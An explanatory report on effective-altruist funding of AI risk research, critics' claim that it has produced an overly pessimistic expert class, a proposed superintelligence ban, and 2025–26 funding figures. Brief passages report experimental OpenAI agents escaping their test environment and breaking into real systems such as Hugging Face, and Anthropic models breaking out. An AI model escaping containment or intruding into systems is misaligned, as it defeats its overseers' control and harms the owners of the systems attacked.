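# Philanthropic funding of AI risk research and policy, and the charge that it has produced a pessimistic expert class

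## The funders, the proposed ban and what capture means

Much of the work on the dangers of advanced AI done outside AI companies and government depends on a handful of philanthropic donors. The largest have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The donors pay for research institutes, academic posts, training programmes for young researchers and fellowships that place advisers in government offices. Critics say this money has produced a class of experts who expect the worst from AI and would be slow to change their minds. Pessimist capture is a short name for what they allege, that experts judge AI risk to be higher than the evidence warrants because of who funds their field.

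The charge matters in practice because of an October 2025 proposal to ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developing it will be safe. If donors have made those scientists more pessimistic, the ban could outlast the danger that justified it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, launched the proposal on 22 October 2025. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), more than 700 people had signed by then. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern machine learning, but also Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Members of the public could also sign. The Statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, including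 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, but the two counts may date from different months.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two requirements for lifting it. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the plan to go ahead must also have "strong public buy-in". The charge of capture bears on the first requirement, which this section calls the consensus condition.

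The text does not define how consensus would be measured, who would declare it, which disciplines' members would count, or what figure would qualify as "broad". Consensus could be measured by polling everyone who publishes at machine-learning conferences or by polling people who work full time on AI risk, and the two polls could give opposite results.

The institute at least had a measure of public buy-in, because it released a US opinion poll alongside the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. So public buy-in and scientific consensus are probably not independent conditions. If much of the public follows scientists' views, a tilt in scientific opinion would affect both.

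Campaigners repeated both conditions in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, but the version in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* requires a consensus that development "can" be done safely, where the Statement uses "will". Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies racing one another would use it. Under the Statement's wording, that doubt alone would keep the ban in place.

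Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits if developers could in practice satisfy the experts. If no developer ever could, the prohibition would in effect be permanent, which is what the critics fear.

Legislators have taken up the idea of a ban, but not always the condition for lifting it. A March 2026 draft by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), the office that drafts bills for US senators, quotes the Statement's consensus wording. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled that September is stricter. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with no clause for lifting it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders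 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, called the prohibition permanent and the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A board of AI experts would advise the agency that enforces the law, but an expert consensus would not end the ban.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

Effective altruism, or EA, goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The founders tried to calculate which cause saves the most lives per dollar. Many people in the movement later turned to AI, and some took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By September 2026 the movement was prominent enough for senior Trump administration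 officials to attack it by name.

Longtermism is the view that future people matter morally, that there could be a vast number of them, and that protecting their prospects should therefore be among our highest priorities. It leads naturally to concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The reasoning is based on expected value. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation if only the eight billion people now alive count, and far more if future generations count as well.

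On this reasoning, a donor can fund work on AI risk without thinking disaster likely. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest of the funders, explained its early interest in AI this way to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". That counts against the crudest form of the charge, that donors need frightening numbers to justify their giving. A subtler worry is that someone who weighs extinction that heavily may refuse to call a system safe at a risk others would accept, so two experts with the same estimate could vote differently on lifting a ban.

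AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems under human control and in line with human intentions. Its technical side includes studying how models work internally and testing them for dangerous behaviour, and its policy side deals with regulation, audits and export controls. The field's pessimism predates most of its funding. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. He originally aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The institute turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. At that time, a small group of private donors funded it.

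Larger donors arrived around 2015. According to Campos and Schiff, the EA figures who gained influence with this money were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's circle. They thought the technical problem was more tractable and expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. This history does not fit the simple claim that EA money made a neutral field pessimistic. The money may still have greatly increased the number of worried people who could make a career of working on AI risk.

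### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). But for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its own *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It now also seeks other donors, and has turned each of its programmes into a fund they can join. The reorganisation also replaced its central grants database with a separate set of featured grants for each fund, which probably makes it harder for outsiders to count its grants.

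Coefficient Giving funds several causes besides AI, including global health, farm animal welfare and housing. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has funded AI safety since 2015 and chooses causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which means how little money a problem already attracts. A funder that looks for neglected fields often becomes the main funder of the fields it enters. Coefficient Giving's dominance in AI safety is therefore weak evidence of a plan to control opinion, though dominance can shape opinion even without a plan.

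Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the other notable early donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn through another non-profit. It describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide what to support. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as Fortune (2020) reported, and gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

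Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises donors. According to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it recommends grants to people who give more than $1 million a year and runs pooled funds, including one for frontier AI. Coefficient Giving helped fund its general running costs early on, so the two organisations are not entirely separate.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, makes grants and runs campaigns. Its co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and its first large gift, $10 million, came from Elon Musk in 2015. Campos and Schiff count Musk among the new donors with weaker ties to the field's original culture. The institute, which organised the Statement, overlaps with the EA-aligned funders, mainly through Tallinn, but they did not create it. Critics aim the charge at the "funded groups", meaning the organisations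 and people who rely largely on EA-aligned donors for their work on AI risk.

### Two meanings of capture

In its classic sense, capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler explained the logic in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry gains a great deal from favourable rules, while each member of the public loses too little to fight them, so the industry gives politicians votes and money and gets the rules it wants. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, so the existing airlines profited at passengers' expense.

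In cultural or epistemic capture, officials or experts absorb a group's outlook and sincerely take it for their own judgement, without any such bargain. The legal scholar James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), used the idea to explain why American regulators regulated banks lightly before the 2008 crash. He argued that they gave more credence to people they identified with, people they saw as higher in status and people they knew socially.

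At least where a ban is concerned, the charge against the AI risk funders is one of cultural capture. A charge of classic capture would require a financial gain, but the donors' investments mostly give them a financial reason to oppose a ban. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The New York Times expected Moskovitz's stake to be worth billions when the company went public, according to an article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). A prohibition on superintelligence would bind the leading companies, and would more likely lower the value of such a stake than raise it. The classic charge does have some force when applied to burdensome safety rules, which arguably protect a leading company from smaller rivals.

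Kwak's bank regulators supposedly started out neutral and drifted, whereas many AI safety researchers were worried before anyone paid them. Opinion in the field could therefore become tilted in two ways. A treatment effect is a change in a person's own opinion caused by the funding or training they receive or the company they keep. A selection effect is a change in the field's average opinion caused by who enters, stays and gets a hearing, without anyone changing their mind. Interviews with sincere, independent-minded researchers would not reveal a selection effect.

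### What would have to be true

The charge holds only if expert opinion is tilted towards high risk, the funding caused the tilt, and the tilt goes beyond what the evidence warrants. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a similar standard for anyone alleging the classic form of capture, by an industry. They have to give a defensible account of the public interest, and show that policy shifted away from it and that the industry's actions plausibly caused the shift.

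A hypothetical example shows why all three parts are necessary. Suppose the evidence, fairly weighed, supports a 10% chance of catastrophe. Without philanthropic money, the experts' average estimate would have been 3%, and with it the average is 8%. The critics are right that the money raised the estimate, but it also brought the experts closer to what the evidence supports. If the average with funding were 25%, the same facts about grants and careers would amount to capture. The 3% is not a neutral baseline either, because AI companies also pay experts, and their money may hold estimates down.

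Surveys can help show whether expert opinion is tilted toward pessimism, provided the comparison group is fair. People who choose to study a danger tend to think it serious, whether or not a rich donor funds them. It is harder to show that funding caused a tilt, because donors seek out people who already share their concerns. Grants and worry would therefore be correlated even if no grant had ever changed the mix of opinion.

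The comparison with the evidence is the hardest part. As Campos and Schiff observe, extinction is by definition a unique and irreversible event, so there are no past cases to check a forecast against. Lesser events help somewhat. In an interview after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Berger told Smith that his colleagues' old predictions were now coming true. Berger has an obvious interest in that reading, and the incident supports warnings about uncontrolled agents better than it supports any particular probability of extinction. It is still evidence, and a fair test has to allow for the possibility that experts are worried because the danger is real.

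For donors to cause a ban that never ends, as the allegation holds, five things have to happen. First, their money has to be large relative to other sources of support, including the industry's. Second, it has to change who becomes an AI risk expert, through grants, training places and jobs. Campos and Schiff report a criticism along these lines, that the field is a "near-monoculture". Third, some of those people have to reach positions where they advise officials. Berger openly hopes for this, and described the specialists whom philanthropy supports as "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". Fourth, their views have to show up in whatever measure of expert opinion a government would consult, which depends on how many of them there are compared with the thousands of AI researchers who have never had a grant from an EA-aligned donor. Fifth, when it is time to decide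 whether to end the ban, enough experts have to start from a high estimate of risk, and so need more evidence than others before they call a system safe, to prevent a "broad" consensus, a threshold nobody has yet set.

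## Who makes the charge and what they say

Critics of effective altruist money in AI disagree about what it does. The loudest say it manufactures alarm. Others say it draws attention away from harm that AI already causes, which suits the large AI companies. A more recent complaint is that effective altruism has become too entangled with those companies to oppose them. Only the first of these is the charge that funding has produced a pessimistic expert class, and the last is nearly the opposite.

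### The argument from half a billion dollars

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the best-known version of the claim about alarm in *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, written for the technology blog Techdirt at the end of 2023. By her count, EA organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on work on existential risk from AI, and none on nearer concerns such as privacy, fairness or jobs. She took her figures from the organisations' own websites and public compilations of grants. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from smaller funders, including the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange before it collapsed.

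Weiss-Blatt next argued that the recipients created the alarm of 2023, chiefly through two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy, published a statement ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered both letters heavily, and then politicians began to consult people with the same views. Max Tegmark took part in a US Senate forum on AI. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, who did not expect humanity to survive the century, proposed a global "kill switch" at the House of Lords. Weiss-Blatt concluded that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" lay behind the panic.

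The grants are real, but the argument that they caused the alarm is weak, partly because of facts she reports herself. Nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds came from Elon Musk, so the half billion probably contributed little to the pause letter. Many of the letter's signatories did not consider AI an existential risk. Funders had also been giving for about nine years before the panic, which by her own account took off after the release of ChatGPT and a New York Times columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot. Philanthropy may have had real influence by ensuring that organisations had letters ready when the public started paying attention, but that falls well short of manufacturing the alarm.

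In a 2024 follow-up, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argued that the movement attracted people with talk of global poverty, then steered them towards AI risk. In a 2011 forum post that she quotes, one of its leaders recommended talking about lives saved in public and letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". The movement's 2017 survey also described newcomers who cared about poverty at first and found AI more appealing as they learned more. That could mean the movement changed people's minds, but a single survey would look much the same if those who found AI risk unconvincing had left. The frankest posts are from 2011 to 2013, before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, so the leaders were already worried when the large grants began.

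In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on Weiss-Blatt, whose total had by then passed $1 billion. Open Philanthropy disputed the account.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, from the same month, describes one way the money could influence what the public reads about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries with donations from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and other funders with EA ties. The fellowships very likely increase the amount of reporting on AI. Testing whether they also make it more alarmed would require comparing the fellows' articles with those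 of other reporters on the same beat.

### From the July letter to the September resignation

Three events in the summer of 2026 turned a dispute among commentators into a national one. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into real computer systems. About a week before or after, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken out, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their testing. On 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the OpenAI incident as his reason.

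On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" such development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

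On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Sanders cited them when he promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

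Coxon's case against the companies was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought their safety work was inadequate against the competitive pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared it would cut corners later. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

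Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he stayed in his job.

### The backlash

The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism followed within days. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini attributes the campaign to fear of losing ground to China and of a stock market fall. Such remarks add no evidence about grants or their effect on people's opinions. They also did not calm the public, at least at first. In a Politico poll soon afterwards, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

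In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, argued that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher. In 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruism (EA) funds. A year later he allegedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. Goertzel added that 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice group, had for years urged young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. He inferred that Coxon had followed that advice and then timed his exit for effect.

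Goertzel concedes that the exact figure for the scholarship is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Even if every biographical detail is correct, the details point to a selection effect, in which someone already worried about AI received support and went to work where he could learn more. They do not show that a grant changed his mind, and a person after money would have stayed another two months. Goertzel does have a fair point about how to read the story, though. Many people took it as the conversion of a neutral engineer, but if Coxon arrived with strong views, his resignation is weaker evidence of how working at an AI company affects an open-minded person.

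The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, extends the charge to a whole system in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who report them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. It compares the evaluators to the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation, and names one person who has worked in both fields.

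The incentives the foundation describes are plausible, especially for groups that hope governments will make their services compulsory. But METR, its leading example of an evaluator, is a weak one. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive once favoured open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. The first objection has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate, and the second concerns public money rather than philanthropy. The summer's most alarming incident also became public because the companies involved disclosed it.

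### The Stanford Review's evidence for a plan

The most detailed investigation appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reported evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It alleged that they had used the July letter, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation for that purpose.

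Wang traced the connections of two non-profits that gave the letter organisational support, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, since 2015, and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang also notes that Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced an AI bill on the same day, had received campaign donations from Anthropic.

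These details show that the letter's organisers belong to a network with common donors, which readers of the letter have good reason to want to know. They are much weaker evidence of a plan, because in a field with so few funders most organisations have donors in common anyway. If four in five AI safety groups took money from the same few donors, about 64% of randomly chosen pairs would share those donors without any plan (0.8 × 0.8). Even if a plan guaranteed a shared donor, finding one would multiply the odds of a plan by only about 1.6, so a reader who first thought a plan 10% likely should now think it about 15% likely. An email from before 21 July setting out how to exploit the next accident would be far stronger evidence, but Wang's account of the letter's organisers rests on jobs, donations and forum accounts.

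The timing also counts against the premeditation claim. Philanthropists did not arrange for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If the organisers drafted the letter before the break-in, the incident did not prompt it, and if they wrote it in the following week, they were reacting to news as campaigners usually do. Any open letter with over a thousand signatures takes coordination. The dispute is over whether the signatories meant what they signed, and Hedley's career does not show what Meta's chief scientist believes.

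Wang also overstated what the signatories wanted by describing the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication, made the same mistake in August when it said employees were urging the White House to slow their companies. The letter asked for a way to slow development, which is easier to reconcile with a wide range of opinions about risk than a request for an actual slowdown. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that a thousand employees share the organisers' pessimism.

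### Model Republic's study of the critics

Tyler Johnston investigated the critics of AI safety in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September 2026. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

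All nine had circulated before Coxon's resignation and rose sharply right after it. Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for it. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-affiliated group that campaigns against AI regulation. He concluded that the charge of a funded influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

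He acknowledges that the AI safety side also has many well-funded groups trying to reach the public, and he thinks they deserve scepticism too. He also acknowledges that some of the commentators he counted have uncertain links to industry, and that others with no known links posted heavily, including a few on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype.

The study has much the same weakness as the Stanford Review's. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by then, and a post that popular will set off a burst of replies from its opponents whether or not they coordinate. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so his count can show who was prominent among them, but not what share of all criticism of AI safety came from people with a financial stake. It would be fairer to take a random sample of critical posts and look up their writers' ties.

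Johnston is a party to the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible conduct by AI companies, and OpenAI has subpoenaed it. He discussed the subpoenas on *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Statement on Superintelligence. Someone applying Wang's method would count that appearance against him. It is a reason to check his sample carefully, which others can do because the tweets are public.

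### Attention diverted from present harms

Critics who study discrimination, surveillance and labour conditions make a different complaint, one older than most of the attacks from the right. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in December 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and speeding up a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was among the critics in Politico's 2023 reporting on philanthropically funded fellows in Washington. These critics argue that donors' money leads policymakers, who have limited time, to put speculative dangers first, and that the companies that caused today's problems then get to help design the remedy.

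The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes the argument in most detail. It says existential risk dominated discussion in 2023 and often drew attention away from material harms, so governments neglected to enforce existing laws. It also says philanthropic interest in the subject brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety measures were voluntary and led by companies. The British and American AI safety institutes, for example, developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI.

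This complaint does not depend on the experts' estimates of risk being too high. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the way extreme scenarios crowd out questions of who is accountable now. Someone making this complaint could accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think the money badly spent.

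The part about favouring large companies is hard to reconcile with a case that AI Now itself describes. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill motivated by concern about catastrophic risk, would have placed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. Much of the industry fought it, Anthropic gave it only hedged support, and the governor vetoed it. If worry about extinction mainly served the big companies, they had little reason to resist the bill. AI Now's criticism is more convincing about measures that governments adopted with the industry's consent than about what safety campaigners asked for.

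### Too close to the companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, Connor Williams criticises the movement from the opposite direction. He argues that it is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which Weiss-Blatt had named as a central part of the effort to produce alarm about AI. He has warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs.

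People move from the funders to the companies. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, including how dangerous advanced AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Money moves in the opposite direction. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to a July 2026 essay in Pirate Wires. Coefficient Giving hopes to attract outside donors who can give over $250,000 a year, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes its offer as tempting for newly rich effective altruists in technology. A safety group that hopes for such gifts has a reason to soften its criticism of the company whose shares fund them.

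Critics with opposite fears cite the same wealth. Pirate Wires expects AI employees' pledges to produce well over $100 billion for philanthropy, and warns of a movement rich enough to impose its will on the country. Someone who thinks as Williams does would worry that the movement will be unwilling to stop its own donors.

If grants make the funded experts too alarmed, they will withhold approval for lifting a ban on superintelligence for too long. If ties to Anthropic soften them, they will give approval too soon or oppose a ban in the first place. Both pressures could exist in the same field, and even in the same person, because someone can think the risk is high without wanting to stop. Hubinger thinks AI may well kill everyone, yet he works at Anthropic, which is building it, because he believes the company is trying its best. Counting him as a pessimist therefore doesn't show how he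 would vote on lifting a ban.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Much of the writing about manufactured alarm argues that a view is wrong because donors paid for it. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, judging a belief false because of where it came from. A correct calculation would still be correct if a tobacco company had paid for it. Likewise, whether Hubinger's estimate is right depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and a list of grants is not evidence about either. Supporters of regulation can make the same mistake. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial stake in defeating AI regulation, but its arguments against regulation may still be sound.

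Origins matter more when people cannot check the reasoning and must take the experts' word. The consensus condition puts a government in that position, since it would take agreement among scientists as a sign that superintelligence is safe. The more independently the scientists reached that agreement, the stronger the evidence it provides. Under a standard statistical formula, n equally reliable experts whose errors have an average correlation of r give a combined estimate as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. Even if r is only 0.1, a hundred experts give an estimate about as precise as nine independent experts would.

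Common funding could produce correlated errors if donors choose people who reason alike or if people lose jobs for dissenting. A common employer or years on the same internet forum could do the same. But experts may also agree because they have looked at the same good evidence, which need not involve any error. A map of who funds whom can therefore show where to look for correlated errors, but it cannot measure them. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the experts share, and adding more experts from the same pool would not remove it.

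Coxon and Hubinger are eyewitnesses to what people inside the AI companies believe, and their histories hardly matter on that question unless they are lying. But they belong to the same professional circle, so Hubinger's agreement is weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct than a stranger's would be. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, takes a similar view in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long and hostile history of the rationalist community from which many AI safety researchers came. According to the summary by Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that published a translation, he accepts that Coxon may be sincere but objects that the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. He proposes compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside oversight.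 These measures would make expert agreement more trustworthy whether the experts are currently optimistic or pessimistic.

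## Who pays for AI safety work and who pays for its opponents

Donors can sway a field only if they give a lot compared with what others pay the same people. Coefficient Giving still dominates philanthropic funding of AI safety, though its share is probably falling. AI companies have far more to spend than all the philanthropists combined, and some of the largest philanthropists have invested in those companies.

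### Philanthropic giving in 2025 and 2026

The fullest public count of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a platform where people propose projects and donors fund them publicly. It compiled its figures from grant databases, job adverts, forum posts and private messages, and warns that many are best guesses. The amounts below come from the 1 November 2026 edition, and the percentages are calculated from them.

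| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
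| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Philanthropic giving to AI safety would therefore more than triple in a year. Coefficient alone expects to commit about twice as much in 2026 as Weiss-Blatt counted for all EA organisations from 2014 to 2023.

Several of the other organizations are new. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit interested in AI misuse and in whether AI systems can suffer or cooperate. Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from the major AI companies and their employees. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, advises several donors on the same applications.

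The field was much smaller two years earlier, but how much smaller is unclear. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's AI safety spending in 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, at about $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts it at $168 million, counting technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The lower number probably covers only technical research, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. On the wider definition, Coefficient's commitments rose to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure.

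### Why the totals differ

For 2025, Coefficient reports $351 million and Manifund $409 million. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from its GCR Opportunities Fund. The second list probably includes some grants for other work, since GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. The first list is incomplete. It totals less than the $351 million, even though Coefficient's description of that sum does not mention grants for AI policy. These errors have opposite effects on the total, so the true figure for 2025 could be above or below $409 million.

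The gaps are larger for 2026. Three grants Coefficient has announced were missing from its public lists: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. By the autumn the two lists showed about $287 million for the year, less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Published totals can also change. Over two weeks in September, the 2025 total for the GCR fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient redated or reclassified some grants.

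Some of the money committed in 2026 will also reach researchers in later years, since Redwood's $70 million covers two years and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. The gap between commitments and payments may explain why Coefficient's figures are hard to reconcile. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half of that is a one-off allocation to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Adding more than $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity takes the total past $2 billion, before any money for farm animals or housing. The $1 billion for AI is best read as a rough estimate of the year's commitments.

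Some money appears in the table twice, for example when Coefficient pays BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and BlueDot makes its own grants. The effect is small, since removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons from the 2026 column would raise Coefficient's share only from 54% to 56%.

The forecasts for other funders are less reliable. An August edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected $350 million from Longview, but Manifund has since cut that forecast to $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its programme on AI safety and protection against misuse, but by November it had not published a list of them. Forecasts have also been too low. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's own AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

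### Is one funder becoming less dominant?

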